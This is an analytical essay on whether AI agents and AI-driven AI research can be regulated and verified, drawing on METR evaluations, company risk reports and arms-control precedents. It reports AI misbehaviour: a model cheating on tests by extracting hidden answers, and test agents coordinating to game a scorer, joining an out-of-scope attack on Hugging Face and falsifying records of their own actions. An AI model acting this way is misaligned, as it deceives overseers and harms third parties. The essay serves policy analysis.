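Memory can greatly affect how well a model performs. The record eventually grows too long for the model to read at once, so the software has to shorten it or keep notes. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent on a set of unfamiliar interactive puzzles, at a cost of $26,000, using software that let it carry forward notes of its choice. With software that also preserved its reasoning between requests, it scored 99.9 per cent for $19,000. An evaluator who had tried only the first version would have badly underestimated the model.

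An agent's permissions determine what it can do. An operator might let it read one folder, or might give it an email account, a payment card and the right to start other agents, and can switch from one to the other in a moment.

A loop and some permissions turn almost any model into an agent, but often a poor one, as OpenAI found when it tested gpt-oss on hacking. Developers make better agents with reinforcement learning on long tasks. The model may take hundreds of actions and earn a reward only at the end, if its work passes an automatic check. Training makes the kinds of action that led to rewards more likely. These include testing its own work, recovering from mistakes and persisting, but they can also include tricks that fool the check.

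This training changes the weights, so it is the part of autonomy that an inspector might find in a model file. But companies use the same trained model for their chatbots and their agents, and the training also helps a programmer who only asks the model questions.

### How long a task can an agent finish?

The evaluation group METR measures this ability by the length of the tasks that a model can complete. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, it pays skilled professionals to do tasks in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and times them. It then gives a model tools and a loop, runs it six times on each task, and fits a curve to the results. In one notation the curve is:

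P(success) = σ(β · (log₂ h − log₂ t))

Here t is the time a person needs to do the task, σ is the same S-shaped function that the Epoch Capabilities Index uses, and β determines how fast success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the agent succeeds half the time, so METR calls h the 50 per cent time horizon.

The length of task an agent can handle depends heavily on how reliable it has to be. Suppose h is 16 hours and β is 0.6. The agent then succeeds 80 per cent of the time on tasks of about 3.2 hours, but 99 per cent of the time only on tasks of about five minutes. METR does not publish a 99 per cent horizon, because measuring one would require many more very short tasks.

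The horizon measures task difficulty, though people often mistake it for the time an agent can work unattended. Agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than a person would.

In June 2026, cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol made the method unreliable. METR (2026) detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same software. In one task the model extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*, the model's time horizon ranged from 11.3 to more than 270 hours, depending on how METR treated the cheating, and METR considered none of the figures reliable. METR was also running out of tasks long enough to test such models, since it regarded any result above 16 hours as unreliable.

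METR's next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), came out on 20 November and added much longer tasks and some open-ended ones. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, citing the technology publication The Information, reports that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months. At that rate, the horizon grows tenfold in a year, and if a law forbade agents with a horizon of more than one working month, companies would reach the limit in about seven months.

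The growth rate is more certain than the horizons themselves. When ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in how long the human testers took, the doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent. But a systematic error as large as the differences between testers would raise or lower every horizon by a factor of 2.3. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains.

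Results on ordinary office work are much weaker. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models real tasks from Epoch AI, and none met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares company data with the METR trend at 80 per cent reliability and finds that the trend implies horizons 33 times as long as OpenAI's own figure for internal work and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam inferred the METR horizons from capability scores, so the exact ratios should be treated with some caution, but the direction of the gap is consistent with the other evidence.

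The gap is less comforting than it looks, because METR's longer figures may be a better guide to cyberattacks than to typical office work. Agents do best on tasks whose results a computer can check, since reinforcement learning works best on those tasks. Breaking into a network is one of them, because the intruder either gets in or doesn't.

### Autonomy on sale

Gwern's economic prediction has held up well. OpenAI's personal agents, called Dots, can act on their own initiative to browse the web, send email and make purchases through whatever accounts the user connects. OpenAI opened them to subscribers paying $20 a month on 2 December 2026, as Fortune reports in *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse*. Meta offers its own agent, Muse, to a larger public. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said in October that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up accounts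 in a month and a half, according to CNA's *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy*. The number of accounts shows that the product is no longer a niche one, though it doesn't show how much people let the agent do.

Programmers already delegate a great deal to AI. Jarred Sumner's *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026) describes how Claude moved Bun, a software project of about 535,000 lines, from one programming language to another in 11 days while one engineer supervised. That engineer would have had to read nearly 50,000 lines a day to read each one once. *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (2026), from the newsletter Engineer's Codex, reports that GitHub rebuilt the software behind its Copilot agent as more than 800,000 lines in about three and a half months. The engineer who led most of the work put the AI bill at about $120,000 and thought the job would once have taken a whole team a year or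 two.

In both projects a person set the goal and judged the result. But requiring a person to approve each step would have removed most of the saving. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, from the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, agrees with Gwern that agents are spreading because companies build what users want. It adds that training a model to be more effective tends to make it more driven, whether or not the developer intends this.

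### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, one of OpenAI's security tests produced much of what critics of agents had feared. In the test, ExploitGym, an agent receives software with a known flaw and must write a working attack. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work alone. The fullest outside account is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), which a researcher from the AI safety group Redwood Research helped write.

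Some of the agents had tasks that were impossible because of mistakes in the test. While looking for ways to cheat, they found they could leave messages for one another on a system they shared. About 1,200 agents posted more than 70,000 messages and files on this message board, and about 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face. Their main aim seems to have been to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked.

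The agents organised themselves to a surprising degree. One sent out hundreds of assignments, and the recipients often passed on parts of the work. Some agents risked failing their own task to run experiments the group could learn from. They also looked for ways to falsify the records of their own actions, and METR found small falsifications in about 7 per cent of the transcripts it evaluated.

Greenblatt (2026), the Redwood researcher, writes in a summary of the investigation that the agents had a universal cheat within four hours. It would have worked, but they spent the following days trying to get around a further check that, as far as METR could tell, OpenAI had never built.

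The investigators spent six days at OpenAI and had to leave much of the reading to AI agents that they describe as often unreliable, so some of the counts may be wrong. The central facts are still hard to dispute. Nobody told the agents under investigation to attack another company, and they recognised in their written reasoning that the attack was outside their task but joined anyway.

The escape was still limited. The agents were trying to score well on a test, and METR does not describe any attempt to survive the test or gain lasting power. Activity on the message board had fallen sharply by the end of 13 July.

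The incident is a problem for Drexler's definition because every agent involved was nominally a service, with a bounded task, a bounded set of tools and a run that would end. The bounds failed because the agents found a gap in them, and because 1,200 agents together could do things that none could do alone. The incident is also a problem for companies that sell agents. OpenAI calls one of the models involved a "highly-persistent internal model", and persistence is a large part of what a customer pays for in an 11-day rewrite.

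### Limits short of a ban

Autonomy comes in degrees, so states can restrict agents without forbidding them all. California already requires different permits for testing self-driving cars with and without a person behind the wheel. A regulator could similarly limit the number of steps an agent takes between approvals, the accounts it can use, its spending and its running time, as well as the number of agents running together and communication between them.

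The July incident supports this approach up to a point. If the 700 agents had been isolated from one another, they could not have coordinated an attack, and fewer agents would probably have achieved less. But OpenAI intended to isolate them and failed, on its own computers and with more expertise than almost any customer or government has. So someone should try to break a limit on agents before anyone relies on it.

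Human approval is also a weaker safeguard than it sounds. Someone who has to confirm hundreds of harmless steps a day will stop reading them carefully. The agents in July were also working on ways to make a record show a different command from the one they had run.

Better training may help without reducing autonomy. After the incident, OpenAI built a test of whether a model goes beyond its assignment when the task is difficult or impossible. noze's *GPT-6 Astra* gives the rates as 48.2 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol without its production safeguards and 0.0 per cent for GPT-6 Astra. In a simulation using more than 54,000 of its internal programming tasks, OpenAI found that Astra still drew flags for serious misbehaviour, though about half as many as Sol. OpenAI acknowledges that a model may behave better because it detects a test, and it designed the first test around a known failure.

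Even so, these results count against using the degree of autonomy as the main measure of danger. Astra completes longer tasks than Sol and appears less likely to exceed its instructions. But if someone tells it to take over a company's network, as in the Zero Energy test, it is much more dangerous than Sol.

### Could an inspector find the agents?

Inspectors would have to measure both what a model can do by itself and what its operator lets it do. Time horizons measure the first, but they can be wrong by a factor of two or more even when the model doesn't cheat. Permissions are easier to establish because they are written in the operator's settings, but the operator can change them as soon as the inspector leaves, a problem that doesn't arise when inspectors test a sample of uranium.

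A company can turn a chatbot into an agent without buying chips or training a model, so there is little sign of the change from outside. Thousands of agents working together use a lot of computing power, but so do thousands of people talking to a chatbot, and an inspector could not tell the two apart by measuring a building's electricity use. The inspector would need the operator's logs and some confidence that the agents had not edited them.

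People want agents like Dots and Muse for lawful uses, so the line can't be set low enough to exclude them. A higher line might be tolerable, because few subscribers need an agent that can recruit hundreds of others or spend without limit. A government could require a licence for large groups of agents and leave personal ones alone. Such a rule would affect software companies and developers more than households. Developers launch agents by the tens of thousands just to test a model.

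A boundary based on the ability to act alone would protect against some dangers better than others. It fits loss of control best, because a system that never acts by itself can hardly escape human control. A novice who wants help with a pathogen needs only a chatbot. In cyberattacks, an agent saves time and reduces the skill an attacker needs, but a criminal could satisfy a rule requiring human approval by pressing a key before each command. GPT-6.2 Astra typically needed about 15 hours to take over the Zero Energy network, so a few people working in shifts could have approved every step.

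A state seeking a decisive advantage might not need agents either. Drexler argued that a collection of bounded services could, in principle, do everything people expect of a superintelligent agent. If some of those services design weapons, break codes or advise engineers on building the next model, the state could get far ahead of its rivals with a person in charge of each service.

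## Is AI used for AI research a class of its own?

Advice on building the next model could be the most valuable service in Drexler's collection, because a better model would improve all the other services. AI research is probably also the use of AI with the widest support for being treated as a separate class. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all single it out in their safety rules, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants a law to restrict it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons for slowing down: the attack on Hugging Face, and much faster progress in AI since about the summer. He attributed the faster progress mainly to AI's growing ability to help build the next generation of AI, a process called recursive self-improvement.

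*Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration*, a pilot study from METR, notes that some economic models predict many years of progress compressed into months. That would matter to a state even if its rivals were close behind. Suppose one country is six months ahead of another, and each country's research doubles in pace once its AI models reach a certain level. By the time the rival reaches that level, the leader has gone beyond it by what would previously have been a year's progress. The rival is still six months behind, but the gap in ability has doubled, and it will keep growing if the pace keeps rising. The rival's best way to catch up might be to steal the leader's model weights.

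### The loop and what slows it

The loop starts when a company gives its newest model to its own researchers. The model writes code, sets up experiments, monitors training runs and fixes the ones that fail. The researchers can then test more ideas, some of which lead to better algorithms, cleaner data or better training tasks. The company uses these improvements to train a stronger model than it could otherwise have trained on the same chips. The researchers then use the new model, which takes over a larger share of their work.

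This speeds up over time only if the models' help grows faster than the remaining problems get harder. Let s be the factor by which each new model speeds up research, and w the factor by which each generation takes more work than the last. Then

time for the next generation = time for this one × w / s

If s is 1.5, w is 1.3 and the current generation takes six months, the next two generations take 5.2 and 4.5 months. If s is only 1.2, the next two take 6.5 and 7.0 months, so the loop slows down even though AI is helping. These numbers are illustrative, and s and w are hard to measure in a real company.

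Computing power limits the loop because a large training run occupies the chips for weeks or months, however quickly the researchers prepared it, and smaller experiments need chips too. Amdahl's law describes this kind of limit. If a fraction f of a job becomes k times faster and the rest doesn't change, the job takes (1 − f) + f/k of its original time. If programming takes up half of a project's time and becomes 50 times faster, the project still takes 51 per cent of its original time. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, from June 2026, reports one such limit inside the company, where people could not review code as fast as Claude wrote it.

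Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, calculates how much faster researchers would have to become to double the overall rate of progress. That rate is a + c, where a is the contribution from better algorithms and c is the contribution from larger training runs. To double it without buying chips any faster, algorithms have to improve at 2a + c, which is 2 + c/a times the old rate. That is three times the old rate if the two sources contributed equally, and two and a half times if algorithms contributed twice as much as chips.

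Researchers also need experiments to find better algorithms. Cotra assumes that their labour and their computing power matter equally, so algorithmic progress grows with the square root of labour. On that assumption, labour has to speed up roughly four to nine times. The requirement rises as the easy ideas run out, and Cotra settles on about ten times, with a lot of uncertainty.

Others give very different estimates of the productivity gain needed to double progress. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* puts it at about five times. Anthropic had estimated that it would take roughly ten times the gain it was then seeing, which would mean about 40 times, since its researchers had reported a median gain of about four times. A company whose staff work ten times faster could therefore be well past the point of doubled progress or far short of it,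 depending on which estimate is right.

Human judgement is the hardest bottleneck to assess. Anthropic found 129 moments when one of its researchers had taken a wrong turn, showed Claude the work up to that point, and had another copy of Claude judge whose next step was better. The judge preferred Claude Opus 4.5's step to the researcher's 51 per cent of the time, and Mythos Preview's 64 per cent. But on 127 moments when the researcher had chosen well, it preferred the models' suggestions only about 20 per cent of the time. Claude had become useful for catching mistakes but was still far from replacing a skilled researcher who was choosing well.

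In another experiment, Claude agents worked on a whole research problem: how well a weaker model can supervise a stronger one. In a week, two researchers had closed about 23 per cent of the gap between the worst and best possible results. The agents closed 97 per cent in 800 combined hours of work, at a computing cost of about $18,000. People had still chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the method didn't transfer cleanly to full-size models. Anthropic responds to doubts about AI's judgement by arguing that most progress in AI comes from scaling something up, finding what breaks and fixing it. That seems right for most of the recent past, though a loop that relies only on such work might stall when it needs a new idea.

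### Looking for a separate research model

If a special kind of model did AI research, states could restrict it and leave ordinary products alone. The best-known purpose-built system is AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025. It stores computer programs and uses Gemini models to modify them. It then tests every new version automatically and uses the best ones as starting points for the next round.

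AlphaEvolve made one calculation in Gemini's training 23 per cent faster, which cut the total training time by 1 per cent. By Amdahl's law, that calculation must have taken up only about a twentieth of the time. So AI was already helping to speed up the training of its successor in 2025, but the gain from each round was tiny.

AlphaEvolve is also a weak candidate for a separate class. Its ability to propose good changes comes from Gemini, a commercial model, and the software around Gemini is much easier to rebuild than the model. AlphaEvolve can work only on problems that a computer can score. An inspector who found a copy would learn little, since companies also use such systems to schedule jobs in data centres or design chips.

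OpenAI said in *Research acceleration*, in September 2026, that it had met its goal of an "automated research intern" and was aiming for an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Intern and researcher are levels of competence, which a company can reach by improving its general model and giving it more tools, without building a different kind of model from the ones it sells.

General coding models already do most of the programming in AI research. Anthropic reports that Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code the company adopted in May 2026, up from a low single-digit share before February 2025. By September the share was over 90 per cent, according to Infobae's report on the company's securities filing. Customers pay for the same skills that AI research requires. For example, a hospital data scientist who trains a small model to read scans also has to clean data, run experiments and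 work out why training failed.

When Fable 5 customers ask about building frontier models, a block sends them to an Opus model. The block therefore restricts what people may do with Fable 5. The ability is still in the weights, and Anthropic's own researchers can use it.

### Thresholds that describe a company

The three companies' safety frameworks each set a threshold for when AI research becomes dangerous. Cotra quotes the one in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. The other two are in the 2025 versions of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*.

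| Company and date | Threshold | What has to happen |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Dramatically accelerated progress | Abilities improve twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI is a plausible cause |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | High | The model helps every researcher as much as a very good mid-career research engineer would, compared with 2024 |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Critical | An agent outperforms human research scientists, or a new generation takes a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months |
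| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Acceleration | AI has made progress in AI substantially faster than its historical rate |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Automation | The model can do all the work of any Google team that improves AI, at a similar cost |

Only some of these describe what a model can do. Anthropic's threshold, Google DeepMind's acceleration level and half of OpenAI's Critical level describe how fast a company is progressing. A model that doubled progress at Anthropic might do much less for a company with a tenth of the chips. Unlike uranium enriched to 60 per cent, which is highly enriched wherever it is, the same weights could therefore count as dangerous at one company but not at another.

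There is still good reason to measure speed. In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and found that its argument did not account for the possibility that AI could substantially speed up research before fully automating it. A threshold triggered only by an automated researcher would catch this speedup too late.

### What the companies measured in 2026

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September, proposes tracking how much of the research AI performs, how well people oversee the agents, and how the company divides its computing power. The company estimates that Claude led 26 per cent of its research and development in August, up from under 1 per cent in February, though people still supervised this work. The rise is more informative than the exact share, because Claude models did the rating and "led"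 is a matter of judgement. The figure also doesn't show how much faster the company was moving, since Claude could lead a quarter of the work and finish it no sooner than people would have.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, from November, estimates that in October the company's agents completed without help 46 per cent of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 per cent in March. Agents succeeded 79 per cent of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25 per cent at writing the code that serves models to users. The estimate covers tasks that staff chose to hand over. Staff probably hand over harder tasks as they grow more ambitious, in which case the doubling understates the agents' improvement. But the October rate may overstate the agents' ability if staff keep back work they expect the agents to fail at.

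Neither company's figure measures the pace of progress. METR tried to measure that at Anthropic between August and October. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that a small team spent 11 weeks reviewing performance data, training compute, staffing figures and surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees. The team did not try the unreleased models, and Brinsa (2026) notes in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that METR did not ask for access to them.

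Most of the team concluded that, on tasks with clear instructions and checkable results, Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025. A rate of 1.3 or 3 times the earlier pace would not have surprised them. On Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, scores rose 1.9 times as fast as before, with a confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other assumptions about how difficulty varies between tasks gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and most fitted the data about as well. When the team added other companies' models, the estimate fell to 1.4.

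METR confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause of the acceleration. It subjectively estimated that AI accounted for about 80 per cent of the acceleration in October, while other factors had probably mattered a lot in late 2025. A slow period at Anthropic before then could also make the later rise look larger than it was. In its summary of the findings, Globaia adds that the speed-up comes mainly from AI assisting researchers, and that these researchers describe only "signs of life" of autonomous work on the most important parts of training.

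In informal emoji polls, staff also estimated that the best internal model made them, on average, about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated this as very loose evidence. The result is close to the tenfold figure that Cotra's arithmetic requires, but the match is weak evidence because other estimates range from five to 40 and people judge their own productivity poorly.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, so readers cannot check the most important part of the case. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. Brinsa reports that Anthropic's Sam McCandlish acknowledged the redactions made the work harder to check, and agreed that AI was speeding up research by an amount that was hard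 to state exactly. The company's reason for the redactions is plausible, since a description of what makes research faster would also show other developers how to speed up theirs. But it will also apply to any future inspection, and more strongly as the methods improve.

Google DeepMind, by contrast, reported in October no significant speed-up in its AI progress, although AI wrote most of its production code, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*. Its internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, and a person still had to steer or contribute to about 88 per cent of code changes. The company attributed the unusually high score of one new model, Gemini 4 Argon, to more computing power and organisational investment.

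On 29 November, in an interview reported by The News International, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the lab's leaders, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's recent gains. Perhaps a lot changed in a month, or he may have used the term for any help that AI gives in building its successors. Such help would be compatible with steady progress, because a company may need more and more of it just to keep its old pace. If a regulator asked two companies whether AI was "improving itself", one that had doubled its speed and one that had not sped up at all could give the same answer.

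### 1.97 against a threshold of 2

In its public risk report in August, Anthropic said that AI had sped up research significantly but had not doubled its pace. Brinsa reports that Anthropic was less certain in the private version, where its central estimate was just under a twofold speed-up and it considered a higher figure than twofold plausible. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 times from one of the company's leading indicators.

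METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the models it had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe. But METR thinks those models had plausibly already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. In early November, Anthropic said in a securities filing that it "may imminently meet" its threshold for dramatic acceleration. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, thinks the company has already crossed that threshold.

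Reactor designers also work just under a limit, with fuel enriched to 19.75 per cent, but a laboratory can tell that fuel apart from uranium at 20.25 per cent. Estimates of acceleration are too imprecise to separate 1.97 from 2.03, because reasonable choices of method move the answer between 1.1 and 2.9. The company also makes the first estimate and decides how much of the evidence other people may read.

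### From a forbidden model to a waiting period

Amodei's proposed law would not depend on identifying a dangerous model. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) lists five principles, including a speed limit to prevent "full" recursive self-improvement, in which models build their successors without human involvement or understanding. Amodei regards self-improvement as a spectrum. At the harmless end, companies have for years used models to make chips run more efficiently and to write code that filters data.

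He suggests drawing a line on that spectrum with a waiting period. Nobody could use a significantly more capable frontier model to improve the abilities of future ones for the first 60 to 90 days, and a government agency could lengthen the wait substantially. Anthropic has adopted, as an experiment, a 14-day wait after training each model that advances the frontier. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that the 14-day wait could grow over time.

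The rule would apply to how the model is used, so a company could sell it to programmers and law firms on the first day while its own researchers waited to use it. The Acheson-Lilienthal plan of 1946 also divided activities into safe and dangerous ones, but its dangerous activities needed mines and separation plants, which a visitor could recognise.

In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2026) thinks 14 days is far too short. He supposes that after six more generations, Anthropic could no longer stop its AI. Six waits of 14 days would delay that point by at most 84 days, even if no progress happened during them. He also objects that Anthropic will not adopt the longer wait unless its competitors do. In his view, a company on course to destroy the world should take any chance to delay doing so, whatever others do.

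Anthropic had answered that argument in June, saying that one company could pause immediately but that this would mostly change who was in front. This is a stronger argument against a permanent stop than against a longer wait. Anthropic has already accepted a 14-day delay on its own, so it evidently thinks some delay is acceptable, but it has not explained why it should wait two weeks rather than four.

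*A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) tests the proposal in a forecasting model from the AI Futures Project. In that model, a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by 126 days, and a 14-day wait by 37. Häggström's method would give 360 days for six 60-day waits. The forecasting model gives a much shorter delay because researchers keep working with the previous AI model, which is only slightly worse. Amodei had written in September that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. A 60-day wait would fall well short of that unless the agency extended it.

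These results depend on a model of a process that nobody has observed, so the exact number of days means little. The reason for the short delay is more reliable. A company waiting to use its newest model can still use the previous one, so it loses only the difference between the two, and frequent small releases would make that difference smaller. The wait may be more useful as time for testing than as a delay, because evaluators could look for sabotage or deception before the model has access to the code that trains its successor.

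Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects to the assumptions behind the plan. He agrees that a federal law should leave states free to go further and should not weaken companies' liability. But he thinks Amodei asserts without argument that competent operation and moderate caution can make the risks very small. Amodei hopes to lead the industry by example in a "race to the top" on safety. Mowshowitz replies that Anthropic is also racing to superintelligence, which pushes others to do the same, and that its best practices are still badly inadequate. If he is right, a waiting period would slightly slow a dangerous project and might make it look responsible.

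### Checking who used which model for what

An outsider would first need to know when the wait began. Developers save many intermediate versions of a model and may keep training it after staff start using it, so a company could describe a model its staff already use as unfinished. METR found a more useful date in Anthropic's records, the day most employees got access to a model. An inspector could count from that day, unless a small research team had already been using the model for weeks.

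Someone would also have to decide which work counts as AI research. Fixing the software that distributes jobs among chips helps both customers and training runs, and a study of why a model deceives people may also show how to make it more capable. Indirect help is even harder to classify. The new model could write practice problems for its successor, or its answers could be used to improve the older model that researchers are still allowed to use. A strict rule would have to cover both. If the model is on sale, the rule would also have to apply to customers, since a rival developer could buy access and use it for the forbidden research.

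The company's logs would settle many of these questions, because they could show which model answered each request, who sent it and which files the model changed. An evaluator could read a sample. Amodei calls embedded evaluators, outsiders with access like an employee's, the key step for verifying any commitment to slow down. He compares them to the supervisors that regulators place in banks. The comparison is sensible within one country, where a regulator can punish a bank for keeping a second, hidden set of accounts.

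This is much less reassuring between rival states. A Chinese inspector who could read Anthropic's research logs would learn what Anthropic redacted from METR's report, so the United States would be unlikely to agree, and China would object to American inspectors for the same reason. Monitoring from outside the building wouldn't help, since a power meter can't show what the agents are working on. Anthropic itself observes that training runs are far easier to hide than missile silos, and a breach of the waiting period need not even involve a training run.

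### Models kept inside the company

Regulators could instead set apart the models that a company uses but does not sell. Checking whether a model is on the market is much easier than checking whether it speeds up research. Unsold models are also often the strongest. Anthropic's unreleased November model, for example, scored higher than the company's best product on its capability index.

The public models can also give a misleading picture of the pace of progress. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that the public models alone fit steady progress with a single jump at Mythos Preview. The acceleration METR reports becomes clear only when internal models are included.

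METR's *Progress Report* (2026) provides some evidence of danger as well. It describes a study of the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR judged it plausible that the agents working there could launch a small "rogue deployment", operating without anybody knowing, and that they might have a reason to do so. Such agents work close to the weights, the training code and the monitoring systems, which a customer's agent cannot normally reach.

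But "internal" describes a stage that nearly every product passes through. A model leaves the category when it is released, even though its weights don't change. The category also includes failed experiments and half-trained versions that pose no danger, and its size depends on how long companies hold models back. Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models on 30 November so that safety and security work could keep up. During the pause, Anthropic's researchers can use a new model from the fifteenth day, but its customers cannot use it at all. The waiting period alone would have the opposite effect. A pause in releases protects the public from misuse, but it also widens the gap between what the company has and what outsiders can examine.

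Whether a model is used internally is therefore a better basis for reporting requirements than for bans. A law could require developers to tell a regulator when they start using a model internally, what it is allowed to access and how staff monitor it. California's SB 53 already requires large developers to send state officials summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use.

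### A small number of lawful users

A rule on AI research would interfere less with lawful demand than the other candidate rules. Hospitals, law firms and most software companies never build frontier models, so a ban on using AI to build them would not directly restrict these customers, though they would get the next product later. Nearly all of the burden would fall on a handful of developers, and it would be heavy because they rely on faster research to compete with each other.

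This class is hard to measure because doing so means comparing a company's rate of progress with the rate it would have had without AI, and nobody can observe the second rate. Better tests would help only partly. Kinniment and colleagues found that the abilities relevant to AI research are improving rapidly in public models and also becoming harder to measure. A model can also enter the class without any visible step, since a researcher only has to ask the new model a question about training.

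How much a limit on self-improvement would add to safety depends on the danger. GPT-6.2 Astra took over the Zero Energy network without improving any other model, and a novice who wants help with a pathogen doesn't need a model that can do AI research. The limit would at most delay stronger versions of these threats. It is much more relevant to loss of control and decisive advantage, which become more likely if one developer's models improve faster than anyone can check them or catch up. Even with the limit, a developer could reach the same level more slowly by having people do the research, with or without help from an older model. And a government that wanted a decisive advantage would have the strongest reason to ignore the limit, and could do so inside its own data centres.

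## What can states ban, verify or deter without a sharp line?

A government with its own data centres will respect a limit on AI only if its rivals can check that it does or punish it if it doesn't. States have enforced limits before on weapons that overlap heavily with civilian industry, including warships, rockets and poison gas. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) attributes much of the difference between arms control's successes and failures to two properties of the technology being controlled.

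"Distinguishability" is how easily an outsider can tell a technology's military use from its civilian use. It is high when the two versions look different, come from separate production lines, are kept in different places and take a long time to convert. "Integration" is how many jobs the technology does in the armed forces and the economy. When military and civilian uses look alike, inspectors have to look closely, and if the technology is also widely used, they learn far more than the agreement requires. Inspectors who search a factory for armed drones, for example, also learn how the country makes its other drones and how many it could produce in a war.

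Vaynman and Volpe coded 24 technologies, several of them in more than one period, which gave 29 cases.

| | Few uses | Uses everywhere |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to tell apart** | Long-range rockets since 1970: agreements with few obstacles | Warships, aircraft, tanks: agreements that rely on intelligence or limited visits |
| **Hard to tell apart** | Nuclear technology, chemical weapons: agreements with intrusive inspections | Cyber weapons, satellites since 1970, drones since 2006: no agreements |

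They call the last combination the "dead zone" because states in it need close inspection but cannot risk allowing it. Only one of its five cases produced a treaty, the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no system for checking compliance.

Satellites moved into the dead zone within about ten years. The superpowers' 1967 ban on nuclear weapons in orbit included no inspections, because American officials were confident they could tell a bomb from a scientific satellite. By the late 1970s spacecraft could manoeuvre and dock, and a craft that can repair a satellite can also sabotage one. In talks on banning anti-satellite weapons, Soviet negotiators repeatedly asked to include the American Space Shuttle. The Americans refused, but struggled to find a way to prove the Shuttle was harmless. Satellites had also become essential to armies and shipping companies, and the Reagan administration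 told Congress in 1984 that the necessary inspections could disclose too much. Three rounds of talks failed between 1978 and 1989. The same governments signed agreements on missiles in 1979 and 1987, so hostility between them does not fully explain the failures.

Soviet missiles and space launchers became easier to tell apart over time. A proposed freeze on ballistic missiles failed in the 1960s because the two used the same boosters and launch sites, and Moscow rejected the inspections needed to distinguish them. Then the Soviet armed forces began putting their missiles in underground silos, while space launchers grew larger and kept flying from well-known sites. In the 1970s talks, the United States no longer asked for inspections.

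Vaynman and Volpe put nuclear technology among the hard cases, even though a laboratory can measure enrichment precisely. The same centrifuges can make reactor fuel and bomb material, so the measurement helps only an inspector who is already inside the plant. States let inspectors in because a nuclear plant reveals little about the rest of their forces. In 1967 West German officials worried that the Soviet Union would use inspectors to steal nuclear technology, but they did not mention any wider military risk. Uranium is therefore easier to inspect both because its enrichment can be measured and because the nuclear industry is separate from other civilian and military activity.

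The scheme is a useful guide, but it explains past cases less well than it appears to. Vaynman and Volpe count motor vehicles as strong support for the dead zone, but states never seriously tried to ban military trucks. The scheme also gives chemical weapons and modern biological weapons identical scores, yet places only the biological ones in the dead zone. Something other than those scores must partly explain why the chemical treaty has inspections and the biological one does not. The chemical treaty is an encouraging precedent for AI because chemistry is used throughout the civilian economy. During the negotiations, chemical companies pressed for limits on inspections to protect their trade secrets, but states still agreed on an intrusive system.

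### Where AI falls in the scheme

Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to fall in the dead zone. The signs of military use would be inside the software, so inspectors would need access to its inner workings, and governments would refuse because similar software runs so much else. This is a forecast, because AI was not among the 24 technologies they studied. They left out technologies whose only military use is to improve weapons, such as microprocessors and electricity.

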